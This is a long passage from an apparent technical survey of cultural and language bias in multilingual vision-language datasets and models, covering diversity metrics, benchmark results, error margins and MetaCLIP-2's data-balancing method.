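- Which people and settings should the results describe?
- Who decided which labels and answers are correct?
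- Does the scoring accept equally valid answers?

The last question can change results considerably. The team rewrote twelve correct answers for DROP, a reading test, using a different regional spelling or date order, and the test's exact-match rule accepted only four. Image datasets that require written answers face the same risk when people use different names for the same dish.

Two raters then checked the documentation of all 16 resources. They distinguished information the makers only mention from information users can inspect or apply, such as a data field or a scoring rule.

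| Subject | Resources that mention it | Resources where users can inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced the content | 16 | 16 |
| Intended users or setting | 16 | 0 |
| Annotators | 9 | 0 |
| Spelling, date and unit conventions | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of alternative answers | 12 | 11 |
| Web addresses or geographic data | 6 | 5 |

The main finding, in the second row, is that all 16 resources mention whom or what the results are for, but none puts this in a form that users can apply. Dataset creators could do so by labelling each item with the group it is meant to test and reporting a score for each group.

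The finding applies to general-purpose resources, because none of the 16 was designed to cover many cultures. CVQA, which labels every question by country and language, would probably have done better. The five image collections are also used mostly as training data, so it is less surprising that their makers did not specify whose needs a test score should reflect.

### Scoring the variety of ten pictures

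Auditors can also measure how evenly a small set of pictures is spread across countries. Bhatia, Ravi and colleagues (2024), in *From Local Concepts to Universals*, introduced a measure called diversity@k as part of their GlobalRG benchmark. They collected 3,000 pictures, three for each of 20 near-universal concepts in 50 countries. A model then picks the k pictures that best match a word such as "breakfast". If p₁ to pₘ are the shares of the m countries among those pictures, the score is:

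diversity@k = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₘ log pₘ) / log k

The score is usually multiplied by 100, so it ranges from 0 for a dataset from a single country to 100 for one in which every picture comes from a different country.

For "breakfast", CLIP picked two pictures from Canada and one each from Germany, South Africa, Kenya, Australia, Somalia, Italy, Argentina and France. Canada's share is therefore 0.2, and each of the other eight countries has 0.1. With logarithms to base 10, Canada contributes 0.14 and each of the others contributes 0.1, for a total of 0.94. Dividing by log 10, which is 1, and multiplying by 100 gives a score of 94.

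The same ten pictures can also be scored by region. Europe and Africa have three each, North America has two, and Latin America and Oceania have one each, which gives a score of 65. The choice between country and region can matter even more. For "dinner", the first five pictures a model called CoCA picked came from the United Kingdom, Poland, Italy, Sweden and France, which are different countries but all in Europe, so they score 100 by country and 0 by region.

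The formula in the paper divides by log m, but only log k reproduces the published scores. Ten pictures split evenly between two countries would get a perfect score with log m, but they score 30 with log k.

The scores also need to be compared with chance, and the models' results were slightly less varied than a random draw would be. Ten pictures drawn at random from the 150 for one concept would score about 96 on average for diversity by country, because there are 50 countries to draw from. The models averaged between 91 and 95, which Bhatia and colleagues describe as high. For diversity by region, a random draw would score about 70, and the models scored 63 to 67.

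A more basic limit is that diversity@k depends only on labels. Bhatia and colleagues noticed that their models mostly picked breakfasts of eggs, sausages and toast, whichever country the images came from. A hotel breakfast in Nairobi counts as Kenyan, so it adds as much to the score as a dish most Kenyans would recognise as breakfast.

### Grading a picture for several cultures

CAIRE, a tool from Yayavaram, Yayavaram and colleagues (2026), in *CAIRE*, looks at the picture itself and doesn't assume that it belongs to one country. The user supplies a picture and a list of cultures in ordinary words, which can be countries, religions, ethnic groups or cities. The tool then works in three steps:

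1. It finds the 20 most similar pictures in BabelNet, the dictionary network that Babel-ImageNet also uses, and chooses the entry whose name best fits.
2. It retrieves the Wikipedia article for that entry.
3. A vision-language model reads the article, looks at the picture and grades its relevance to each culture from 1 to 5.

A photograph of a djembe, a West African drum, could get high grades for West Africa and the Mandinka people and a low grade for East Asia. The grades are independent, so a dish that several countries share can get a 5 for each of them.

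To test the tool, the team recruited about 20 people in each of ten countries to rate how relevant 400 pictures were to their own country. Half the pictures came from the web and an AI system generated the other half. A second test used 68 rare items, such as local crafts and religious objects. The table compares CAIRE with the same vision-language model without the retrieved article.

| Test | Model alone | Model with CAIRE |
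|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's ratings, web pictures | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Correlation with people's ratings, generated pictures | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| F1 score on rare items | 0.41 | 0.66 |

For common subjects such as weddings and breakfasts, most of the agreement with people's ratings comes from the model, and the article adds little. Even a correlation of 0.66 accounts for less than half of the variation in those ratings, which is enough to compare large groups of pictures but not to decide whether a particular picture belongs in a dataset.

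The gain on rare items is much larger, but the test favours the tool. GPT-4o proposed the items and their cultures, and the team kept only items it could match to a Wikipedia article, the same source CAIRE uses to find the answer. An earlier version of *CAIRE* (Yayavaram, Yayavaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool matched 86% of the rare items to the right entry, and that most of its errors involved concepts missing from BabelNet. The tool would presumably do worse on things nobody has written about, because it has to match them to something else.

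CAIRE could help with the pictures whose captions include no place name, but it will probably match a photograph of an ordinary kitchen to the general article on kitchens, which may contain little about the country in question. An auditor should therefore report how many pictures matched a specific entry and have local people grade a sample of the rest.

### Choosing the yardstick

Measuring bias from counts requires deciding what the right proportions would be. Four common yardsticks are equal shares, population, number of speakers and how often the thing occurs in the real world. The invented example below applies each yardstick to 200 pictures of fishing boats, with captions in a language spoken in four countries. It follows Basu and colleagues in treating a country as over-represented if its share of the pictures is at least 1.5 times the share the yardstick gives, and under-represented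 if its share is less than two-thirds of that figure.

| Country | Pictures | Share of pictures | Equal shares | Share of population | Share of speakers | Share of fishing boats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50% | 25% (over) | 20% (over) | 45% | 30% (over) |
| B | 50 | 25% | 25% | 20% | 10% (over) | 40% (under) |
| C | 40 | 20% | 25% | 50% (under) | 40% (under) | 29% |
| D | 10 | 5% | 25% (under) | 10% (under) | 5% | 1% (over) |
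| Pictures to replace for an exact match | | | 50 | 70 | 40 | 48 |

Every country gets at least two different results depending on the yardstick, and countries B and D are over-represented by one yardstick and under-represented by another. The dataset's makers could truthfully report that they need to replace a fifth of the pictures or more than a third, depending on which yardstick they use. If they choose it after counting, they can pick the one that makes the dataset look least biased.

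The choice should depend on what the dataset is for. Equal shares suit a test set because they make each country's score about equally reliable. In this example, Country D has five times its share of the world's boats, but its ten pictures are still too few to test anything. Population suits a collection meant to reflect how people live, and the number of speakers suits a dataset for one language. If the makers use the number of speakers, they have to decide whether to count people who learned the language later in life, which makes a large difference for Swahili.

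Real-world frequency is the hardest to measure, although it sounds the most objective. Basu and colleagues found usable figures for only eight of their 20 things. On average, 33.8% of countries were under-represented in Re-LAION2B-en and 32.4% were over-represented. The United States was consistently over-represented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often under-represented.

Some of these figures are rough substitutes. For mountains, the team used a list of countries by average elevation, so a high plateau counts as mountainous. For jewellery, it used trade statistics, and 70.8% of countries came out as over-represented. A few countries probably dominate the jewellery trade, so almost any picture from another country puts that country above its expected share, even though people wear jewellery everywhere.

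A target based on real-world frequency can also reproduce inequality. Rich countries have more cars and hotels per person, so a collection that favours rich countries can match real-world frequencies closely and still show little of how most people travel. Because the choice of target is contestable, auditors can publish the raw counts so that others can compare them with a different one. Counts by country also need to be combined with other measures, such as typological diversity for the choice of languages, and only tests of trained models can show how much a skew reduces accuracy.

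### A short documentation checklist

Nayeem and Rafiei end with a checklist of six subjects, and the problems in both audits suggest a few additions. The makers of a multilingual image dataset should publish:

- the people and settings the dataset is meant to represent, and the yardstick they chose before counting
- the source of each picture and text, with its web address where possible
- what any country label means: where someone took the picture, what it shows or where the website is based
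- who chose the concepts and pictures, wrote the texts and judged the answers
- the languages, dialects and conventions for spelling, dates and units
- which alternative answers the scoring accepts
- the number of items for each country, language and concept, including those with no known country
- how they identified countries, with precision and recall on a hand-checked sample from each region
- known gaps, and uses for which the dataset is unsuitable

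## Testing models to find what the bias costs

A model's low test score can have several causes. A model that fails a Tamil question about a photograph of a dosa may be unable to process Tamil, may lack information about dosas, or may have that information but fail to recognise one in the photograph. Researchers try to separate these causes by changing one thing at a time.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a drop suggests |
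|---|---|---|
| The language of the text | Picture and meaning | A language problem |
| The concepts and pictures | Language and task | Unfamiliar concepts, unfamiliar pictures or both |
| A picture replaces a written description | Question and language | A recognition problem |

### MaRVL's controlled study

Liu and colleagues gave MaRVL the same format as the English dataset NLVR2, in which a model judges whether a statement about two photographs is true. Random guessing would score 50% on average. They trained two multilingual models, mUNITER and xUNITER, on NLVR2's English examples, then tested them on MaRVL without translating it. mUNITER averaged 54% and xUNITER 56% across the five languages, compared with about 73% on NLVR2. People averaged 96% on a sample of MaRVL, so unclear statements can't explain the models' low scores.

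A stricter measure counts only statements that a model judges correctly for all four of their picture pairs. Random guessing would get one statement in 16 right, or 6.25%. mUNITER scored 5.7% and xUNITER 7.3%.

To find the cause, the researchers ran two experiments with Chinese:

- They translated MaRVL's Chinese statements into English by hand, which removed the language barrier but kept the Chinese concepts and photographs. Seven models averaged 62.7%, which was 10 points below their average on NLVR2. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to unfamiliar concepts.
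- They translated 250 NLVR2 statements, covering 1,000 examples, into Chinese by hand. The concepts and photographs stayed familiar, but the two multilingual models lost 16 points, which the researchers attribute to language.

The table combines these results with the original Chinese test. Each figure is the average for mUNITER and xUNITER.

| Concepts and pictures | English text | Chinese text | Drop due to Chinese text |
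|---|---|---|---|
| From NLVR2 | 72.6% | 56.7% | 16 points |
| From MaRVL's Chinese part | 62.9% | 55.9% | 7 points |
| Drop due to MaRVL's content | 10 points | 1 point | |

The two drops can't be added together. Subtracting both from 72.6% would give about 47%, which is worse than guessing, but the models scored 55.9% with both problems present. Chinese text had already brought scores close to 50%, so unfamiliar concepts had little room to lower them further. Of the total loss of 17 points, language accounts for 16 if it is counted first, but only 7 if it is counted after concepts. The study therefore shows that either problem alone lowers scores substantially, but not which one matters more.

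The language result is easier to interpret because the pictures and meanings stayed the same. The other comparison changed the concepts, the photographs and the people who wrote the statements, and some of MaRVL's statements may be harder. The models had also been trained on NLVR2, so they had already learned its style. Asking Chinese speakers to write statements about Chinese photographs of NLVR2's concepts would separate some of these effects.

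When the researchers machine-translated the training examples into Chinese, the two models scored about 62% on MaRVL's Chinese part, almost the same as when the test itself was in English. Removing the language barrier in either direction left a similar shortfall, which supports the view that content matters. But the study covers only one language, which has plenty of text, so its estimate of how much each cause contributes may not hold for Tamil or Swahili.

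### How far the language gap has closed

Pictures alone can also cause a gap in performance. Terrance de Vries and colleagues found in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) that object-recognition systems did worse on household items from poorer homes and from many countries outside North America and Europe.

By 2024, the gap between English and local languages depended heavily on the model. On CVQA, Romero and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 75.4% in English and 74.3% in local languages, while LLaVA-1.5-7B, the best open model they tested, averaged 49.6% and 35.5%. Newer models have since replaced both. Researchers still use MaRVL and CVQA, for example in *DiM³* (2026), but newer tests provide the best evidence about recent leading models.

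One of these, *Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026), follows CVQA's guidelines closely. It has about 7,500 questions in 15 African languages and in English, written by native speakers who live in the countries concerned. The researchers also used two text-only tests to check how well each model understood the languages. AfriMMLU tests general knowledge, and AfriXNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for English and the second is for African languages.

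| Model | Afri-MCQA (local pictures) | AfriMMLU | AfriXNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.7% / 76.3% | 94.0% / 83.5% | 89.7% / 76.3% |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 55.2% / 41.5% | 62.2% / 37.6% | 78.3% / 51.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-Omni 7B | 49.8% / 31.3% | 73.8% / 36.1% | 81.1% / 34.3% |

Tonja and colleagues conclude that language is the main limitation, because the drops are larger on the text-only tests. This comparison is unreliable for the small open models, because guessing gives 25% on Afri-MCQA and a model that starts at 50% in English can't lose much more than Qwen did.

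Gemini lost 10 to 13 points on the text-only tests but only 2 on the cultural one. Perhaps a local dish is easier to identify by its local name than by an English description, which would offset some of the difficulty of the language. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) lends some support to this explanation, reporting that text models did better in English than in the local language on culture-neutral questions in all 13 languages tested. Equal scores on cultural questions, like GPT-4o's on CVQA, may therefore hide weaker skills in the local language, and a test needs some culture-neutral questions to detect this.

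Multiple choice also makes models look more knowledgeable than they are. Gemini's score on the English questions fell from about 78% to 38% when the answer options were removed. The small open models scored between 2% and 5% on such questions spoken in African languages. Tonja and colleagues point out that many of these languages are primarily spoken, so a system may be least useful to the people who would most naturally talk to it.

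The language gap has narrowed in more recent models. *MInfoVisQA* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 of them on the same 128 charts and tables in 24 languages. The researchers translated the labels, questions and answers but kept the numbers the same, so differences in results between languages are weak evidence about culture.

| Model | English | Swahili | Tamil | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
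| GPT-6 Astra | 86.7% | 85.2% | 81.2% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.8% | 78.9% | 76.6% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.2% | 78.9% | 74.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.7% | 75.8% | 73.4% | 53.1% |

GPT-6 Astra did almost as well in Swahili as in English, a large change from 2021. Telugu remained harder for all four models. An average can hide a low score in one language. Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model Kimi K3 both averaged about 80.4% across the 24 languages, but Kimi scored only 64.1% in Telugu.

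All 25 models also did worse when the question stayed in English and only the language of the chart changed. The loss was 1.5 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 4.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 17.8 for Chart-R1, a model specialised in charts. Some of the loss may come from imperfect translations or from how the software drew the labels.

The gap is wider for some less-supported languages. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) tests how well models translate text in pictures. On one of its measures, GPT-6 Astra scored 79 when the source text was English and 51 when it was Burmese. The Burmese pictures may have been harder, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 28-point difference.

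Small open models do much worse. Aya Vision 8B scored 49.6% in English and 12.5% in Azerbaijani on the same edited photographs from Manea and colleagues' tests. In *ORBIT* (2026), two small models checking English claims against evidence scored 46–48% when the evidence was in English and 33–35%, close to random, when it was in Tigrinya. In *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026), models built on small open language models scored about 44–50% on CVQA, and multilingual training barely changed their scores.

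A model's size may affect its accuracy more than whether it is open. On a Polish picture test in *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), the large open model Qwen3.5-397B scored 71.5%, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 65.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 65.6%. All three scored much lower on art and entertainment (51% to 60%) than on general image understanding (79% to 87%). The categories may differ in difficulty, but the gap suggests that a model that handles the Polish language well can still do poorly on questions about Polish culture.

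### Where the language failure arises inside a model

A CLIP-style model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which does the same for a caption. The text encoder processes the caption in a series of layers, and a marker at the end of the caption gradually collects information from the words. The marker's numbers after the last layer summarize the caption, and the model compares them with the picture's numbers.

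In *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, Han, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested two recent models, MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2, on 1,000 photographs from XM3600 and measured how often each model ranked the right caption first. MetaCLIP-2 averaged 78.1% in six high-resource languages but 44.1% in Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu.

The researchers tested whether information about a caption's language was displacing information about its meaning in the final summary. A simple classifier could identify the language from the summary alone more than 99% of the time. The researchers removed this signal mathematically until the classifier did no better than chance. Low-resource scores changed by at most 1.5 points, so the signal was probably a symptom of the poor performance in these languages rather than its cause.

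They then used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal calculation and checks whether the result improves:

1. Run the English caption of a photograph through the text encoder and save the numbers for its end marker.
2. Run the Swahili caption of the same photograph, but stop three layers before the end.
3. Replace the Swahili marker's numbers with the English ones from the same layer.
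4. Run the last three layers as usual and compare the result with the pictures.

MetaCLIP-2's score for Swahili rose from 22.1% to 69.1%, close to its English score of 69.4%. Using the marker from an unrelated English caption lowered the average for the five low-resource languages to 7.7%, so the improvement depended on the caption's meaning. The marker didn't have to be English. A French marker raised the Swahili score to 78.7%, and the average of six languages' markers raised it to 88.0%.

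The recovery is less surprising than it looks, because the English marker already summarises most of its caption by the point of the swap. It still shows that the last layers work when they receive a good summary, so the failure occurs earlier in the text encoder. The Swahili marker's numbers already differ from the English marker's in the early layers, and the gap remains wider than it is for high-resource languages.

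Han and colleagues tried a repair that needs no English caption when the model is used. They machine-translated English captions into ten languages, then retrained only the first four layers of MetaCLIP-2 and the first three of SigLIP-2 so that every version of a caption would get a similar representation.

| Languages | MetaCLIP-2 before | MetaCLIP-2 after | SigLIP-2 before | SigLIP-2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
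| Swahili | 22.1% | 42.1% | 12.4% | 35.7% |
| Telugu | 44.3% | 52.0% | 5.2% | 31.9% |
| Average of five low-resource languages | 44.1% | 53.7% | 21.7% | 38.8% |
| Average of six high-resource languages | 78.1% | 79.8% | 63.3% | 68.6% |

The method closed about a quarter of the gap between the two groups without lowering the high-resource average, but it needs good translations. The researchers left out Maori because the translations they tried were too poor, so the method is hardest to use for some of the languages that most need it.

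The experiments don't show why training produced the fault. Languages with less web text diverged more from English, but the comparison covers only ten languages, and languages with little text also tend to have lower-quality text and less suitable tokenization. German is an exception to the pattern, since SigLIP-2 scored only 33.7% in it, about the same as in Hindi.

A photo search built on the original MetaCLIP-2 would probably work much worse for Swahili speakers than for English speakers. This is an inference from error rates, since the study didn't observe anyone using such a service. The repair would do little for a concept that the English training captions never mention.

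### Knowing about something and recognising it

Even in English, a model may be able to describe a concept in text but fail to recognise it in a picture. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* tested both abilities on the same concepts, and every model did much better at description than at recognition. The gap was mostly wider in larger models. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 21 points higher than the 4-billion version on description, but less than 2 points higher on recognition.

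The wording of questions can affect such comparisons. *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on everyday culture in 16 regions with three types of question. The first named a region and asked for the right item, the second named the item and asked for the region, and the third replaced the item's name with a picture. Models lost accuracy when only the wording changed, so a fair test of recognition must compare the picture question with the text question that also asks for the region.

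Models are sometimes better at recognizing what a picture shows than at supplying the background knowledge needed to explain it. *MemeBench* (2026) scored explanations of internet memes separately for what they said about the picture and for background knowledge. All 26 models did worse on background knowledge, by 15 to 29 points. Memes usually show ordinary people or cartoon characters, so the picture is easier to understand than the joke, whereas an unfamiliar drum can be hard to recognize.

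### Using a description of an unfamiliar concept

If a model has never learned a concept, a developer could supply an encyclopedia entry along with the question. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *CROPE*, tested how well this works. They took concepts from MaRVL and a follow-up dataset, and kept those with pages in the fewest Wikipedia editions. *CROPE* has 1,060 questions, in English, about whether a picture shows a given concept. Many of the mismatched pictures deliberately show something similar, so a question about a thavil, a South Indian drum, might come with a picture of another drum.

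LLaVA-1.5 had an F1 score of 82 on POPE, a yes-or-no test of common objects, but only 62 on CROPE, a similar test of culture-specific concepts. Gemini's Pro model fell from 88 to 79, while GPT-4o scored 89 on both. All the questions were in English, so translation can't explain the drops. The open models did better on concepts from Swahili and Turkish speakers than on those from Chinese speakers. Chinese has far more digital text, so the amount of text in a language is evidently a poor guide to how well models recognize concepts from its speakers.

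Nikandrou and colleagues gave open models a Wikipedia summary of the concept, an example picture, or both. Most models did worse with the summary, largely because they answered "yes" more often. Giving them both improved results slightly at best.

They considered two possible explanations, that the summary made the prompt too long or that it contained too little information. When the questions were easier, for example when the wrong candidate was an animal instead of a similar drink, most models benefited from the summary or lost very little. Length alone was therefore not the main problem for those models, although three models did worse with the summary in both versions.

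A test with people makes the other explanation unlikely. Participants who mostly didn't know the concepts scored 73 with the summary, 75 with the picture and 81 with both. The information was useful, and people could combine the summary with the picture.

These results cover open models from 2024 with up to 11 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of what the largest current models can do. Newer models can use supplied pictures in at least one related task. In *Beyond Words Alone* (2026), giving GPT-5.6 Sol the picture raised its share of effective cultural translations from 72% to 81%. Repeating the CROPE experiment with current models would cost little and show whether an encyclopedia entry can now make up for missing training pictures.

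### Judging social norms

Models do worse on social norms than on objects. *NormViz* contains 3,272 pairs of pictures from 16 countries, and the pictures in each pair differ in one meaningful detail. In a Japanese example, a guest gives a plate decorated with four fish in one picture and three in the other. Four is offensive because the Japanese word for it sounds like the word for death, while three has no special meaning. A model must say whether each picture shows something culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral, and a pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. Random guessing would get 11% of pairs right.

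The researchers also gave the models a written description of each picture, first alongside the picture and then in place of it.

| Model | Picture only | Picture and description | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 25.3% | 32.7% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 37.8% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 19.6% | 28.1% | 40.2% |

Descriptions improved the models' results, so the models were missing details in the pictures. Removing the picture improved results even more, which suggests that the picture interfered with their use of the text. But the best model still failed on more than half the pairs, so it often lacked information about the norm or couldn't apply it.

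The descriptions may have made the task too easy, because they were the prompts used to create or find the pictures. They tend to name the one detail that matters, such as chopsticks standing upright in rice, while a real scene contains many others. The gain from using them therefore probably overstates how much the models would improve if they were better at recognizing images.

About 93% of the pictures are AI-generated or AI-edited, which limits how far the scores apply to real life. Models did worse on the real photographs, so the overall score may be too high. Results were lowest for sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia. The models were also worse at spotting inappropriate behaviour than culturally significant behaviour, and missing inappropriate behaviour is the more serious mistake when someone asks whether a gift is suitable.

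### What a narrow benchmark hides

A benchmark can reveal a gap only if it includes concepts the model has not learned. If it uses the same concepts as the training data, the model will look capable in every language. Babel-ImageNet has this limitation because it takes its concepts from ImageNet and gives them names in other languages, which is why a broader test such as Concept-10k is needed.

The choice of test concepts can reverse a ranking of models. Nikandrou and colleagues found that LLaVA-NeXT outscored VILA, another open model, by 86 to 82 on POPE's common objects but scored lower on CROPE's local concepts, by 64 to 75. A developer in Chennai who relied on the common-object test would have picked the worse model for local pictures.

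Progress can also disappear. Suppose a model gives correct answers for 85% of widely photographed things and 45% of local ones, and new training data raises its accuracy on local things to 65%.

| Share of local concepts in the test | Score before | Score after | Visible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 84% | 1 point |
| 50% | 65% | 75% | 10 points |

The improvement for local users is the same in both rows, but on the narrow test it looks too small to justify the cost of collecting the data.

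### How much a small test can show

Even a well-chosen test gives uncertain results if it has few questions per language. CVQA has at least 200 for each country-language pair. For a score p on n independent questions, the usual approximation for a 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 70% on 200 questions has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 6.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 76%. CVQA has nearly two questions per picture, and a model that misreads a picture may get both wrong, so the true interval is probably somewhat wider.

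Small samples make rankings of countries unreliable. Suppose a model's true accuracy were 70% for all 39 of CVQA's country-language pairs. With 200 questions per pair, chance alone would typically produce a lowest score of about 63% and a highest of about 77%. Someone reading the ranking might then wrongly conclude that the model is less accurate for the country at the bottom.

Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than testing each on different ones, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between their scores. Suppose one model scores 70% and another 74% on 200 questions, and they differ on 28 of them. The better model is right on 18 of those and the other on 10. The margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, compared with nearly 9 if each model had answered a different set. The 4-point lead is still smaller than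 that margin, so it could be due to chance.

The same caution applies to the newest results. Each question in Jiang and colleagues' test is worth 0.8 points, so GPT-6 Astra's 9-point gap between English and Telugu is a difference of 12 questions. *VLURes* (2025) used only 78 picture-text pairs from MaRVL's Swahili part and compared GPT-4o's results with xUNITER's 55.5%. Its tasks also differed from MaRVL's, so the comparison can't show how much models have improved on the original test.

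About 900 independent questions per language would reduce the margin of error to 3 points at 70% accuracy. Manea and colleagues had 953, which was enough to show that Azerbaijani was harder for their models but not enough to rank the strongest models in the better-supported languages. If a community can supply only 200 questions, a test of that size can still reveal a 20-point gap, and publishing the answer to every question would let others pool results across tests.

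## Balancing training data across languages at web scale

A hand-made dataset can show where a model fails, but it is far too small to train one. MaRVL and CVQA each have about 5,000 photographs, while OpenAI trained the first CLIP on 400 million pictures. At the rate SEA-VL's contributors supplied photographs, collecting 400 million would take more than 9,000 years. At the estimated fair price of $1.08 each, they would cost $432 million.

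Developers take training pictures from the web, usually with their alt text, a short description a page's author attaches to a picture. Many then keep only the pairs with English text. English accounts for 35% of the 100 billion pairs that Wang and colleagues collected and 44% of a more recent collection from Meta, so an English filter would discard more than half of either collection.

The discarded pictures differ from the ones that remain. Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a picture alone whether its caption was in English. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A much higher score was unlikely, because the same picture often appears on pages in several languages. Some of the discarded pictures show things that seldom appear in English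 captions, such as the yalı, a traditional Turkish waterside house. Others show familiar things, such as stoves, that look different elsewhere.

The common practice of filtering pairs by CLIP score can also favour English, because a model trained on English tends to give English pairs higher scores. Even among English pairs, filtering can lower accuracy on some tasks. Wang and colleagues compared 5 billion pairs chosen by CLIP with 5 billion unfiltered English pairs. Filtering raised accuracy on ImageNet by 0.4 percentage points. But when a simple classifier was given ten examples from each country and then tested on naming the country of a Dollar Street photograph, filtering lowered its accuracy from 27% to 17%.

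### How MetaCLIP-2 selects its pairs

Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, describe a way to select training pairs in hundreds of languages. It extends the method behind CLIP, which limited how many pairs each entry on its English list could contribute. Without a limit, a few common concepts would dominate the training data. The new method has five steps:

1. **Build a concept list for each language.** The entries come from WordNets in 31 languages, from single words and word pairs in the Wikipedia text of 329 languages, and from Wikipedia page titles, ranked by traffic.
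2. **Identify the language of each caption.** Wikipedia has editions in languages that the identification software doesn't distinguish, so the team merged some lists and put the remaining languages in a group called "other".
3. **Match captions to concepts.** A program searches each caption for entries on the list for its language and counts the matches for each entry.
4. **Set a threshold for each language.** Concepts with fewer matches than the threshold count as rare.
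5. **Sample the pairs.** The program keeps every pair that mentions a rare concept and a random selection of the others.

Separate lists prevent confusion between languages. For example, "mit" is a common German word meaning "with", but in an English caption it probably refers to a university.

If a concept has n matches and its language has a threshold of t, each match has this chance of keeping its pair:

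min(1, t/n)

A caption that mentions several concepts has a separate chance of being kept for each one. A photograph captioned with both "music" and the name of a rare drum is certain to stay in the dataset because of the drum, however common "music" is.

OpenAI used a threshold of 20,000 for CLIP's 400 million pairs. Meta's earlier English model, MetaCLIP, raised it to 170,000 for 2.5 billion pairs, which kept the share of matches from rare concepts at 6%. Chuang and colleagues use the same 6% for every language. For each language, their program sorts the concepts from rarest to most common and adds up their matches until the total is as close as possible to 6% of all matches. The number of matches for the concept at that point becomes the language's threshold.

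### A worked example

Suppose English has five concepts with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 900 matches, and each caption mentions only one concept. With a threshold of 50, the first four concepts are rare and supply 100 of the 1,000 matches, or 10%.

A smaller language has the same five concepts with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 matches. The running total reaches 10% of all matches at the fourth concept, so the threshold is 4. The program keeps all ten pairs for the first four concepts. Each pair for the most common concept has a 4 in 90 chance of being kept, so about four of them remain.

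| | English | Smaller language, own threshold | Smaller language, English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 50 | 4 | 50 |
| Pairs kept for the four rarer concepts | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected pairs kept for the commonest concept | 50 | 4 | 50 |
| Expected total | 150 | 14 | 60 |
| Share of the commonest concept | 33% | 29% | 83% |

Reusing the English threshold would leave the smaller language with a sample made up mostly of one concept. The separate threshold prevents this by discarding most of the language's data, keeping 14 pairs out of 100 instead of 60. The smaller language then makes up about 9% of the combined sample, close to its share of the raw data, instead of 29% under the English threshold. The method therefore balances concepts within a language but leaves the languages roughly as unequal as they were on the web.

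### What MetaCLIP-2 gained

Chuang and colleagues trained models of two sizes. The smaller is the same size as the largest CLIP OpenAI released, and the larger is the next standard size up. In the table, XM3600 is the share of photographs for which a model ranked a correct caption first, averaged over 36 languages. Babel-ImageNet is the average score over 280 languages, and CVQA uses questions in local languages.

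| Model | Training pairs | Pairs seen, with repeats | ImageNet | Babel-ImageNet | XM3600 | CVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | English | 13 billion | 79.5% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Smaller | Worldwide | 29 billion | 78.8% | 44.2% | 58.2% | 55.1% |
| Larger | English | 13 billion | 80.4% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Larger | Non-English | 17 billion | 71.4% | 49.9% | 59.9% | 56.8% |
| Larger | Worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5% | 47.1% | 62.6% | 56.0% |
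| Larger | Worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3% | 50.2% | 64.3% | 57.4% |

Multilingual models had usually done worse in English than English-only ones, a problem known as the "curse of multilinguality". The main claim is that the larger model avoided this, scoring 81.3% on ImageNet compared with 80.5% for the earlier English-only MetaCLIP. The smaller model still scored 0.7 points lower than its English-only counterpart.

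The larger model avoided the loss only with 2.3 times as much training. Chuang and colleagues chose that figure so that the model would see as many English pairs as before, with the other languages added on top. When they kept the total at 13 billion pairs, the model lost 0.9 points. They did not train an English-only model on 29 billion pairs, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the other languages.

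The gains outside English are clearer. The best earlier multilingual model in the comparison, a large version of mSigLIP, scored 46.4% on Babel-ImageNet, 62.8% on XM3600 and 49.8% on CVQA. MetaCLIP-2's lead is largest on CVQA, the only one of the three whose makers collected pictures specifically to represent local cultures. XM3600 is a weaker test of culture. *No Filter* found that, with English captions, models trained on English pairs did about as well on it as models trained on worldwide pairs. XM3600's photographs from outside the West seem to come mostly from tourists, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world show cars.

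Recognition of local landmarks and objects improved unevenly. Switching the larger model from 13 billion English pairs to 13 billion worldwide pairs raised its accuracy on GLDv2, a collection of landmarks, from 52.8% to 65.8%, but its accuracy on Dollar Street's household objects stayed at 37.2%. A likely reason is that captions often name landmarks but rarely mention household objects such as stoves.

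### Which parts of the method helped

To test each step of the selection, Chuang and colleagues trained a much smaller model on the same number of pairs each time.

| Selection | ImageNet | Babel-ImageNet | CVQA (local languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English captions, English list | 67.5% | n/a | n/a |
| All captions, English list | 66.9% | n/a | n/a |
| All captions, one merged list | 62.1% | 31.2% | 45.8% |
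| Separate lists, English threshold | 61.1% | 31.5% | 46.5% |
| Separate lists and thresholds | 64.7% | 31.5% | 46.6% |
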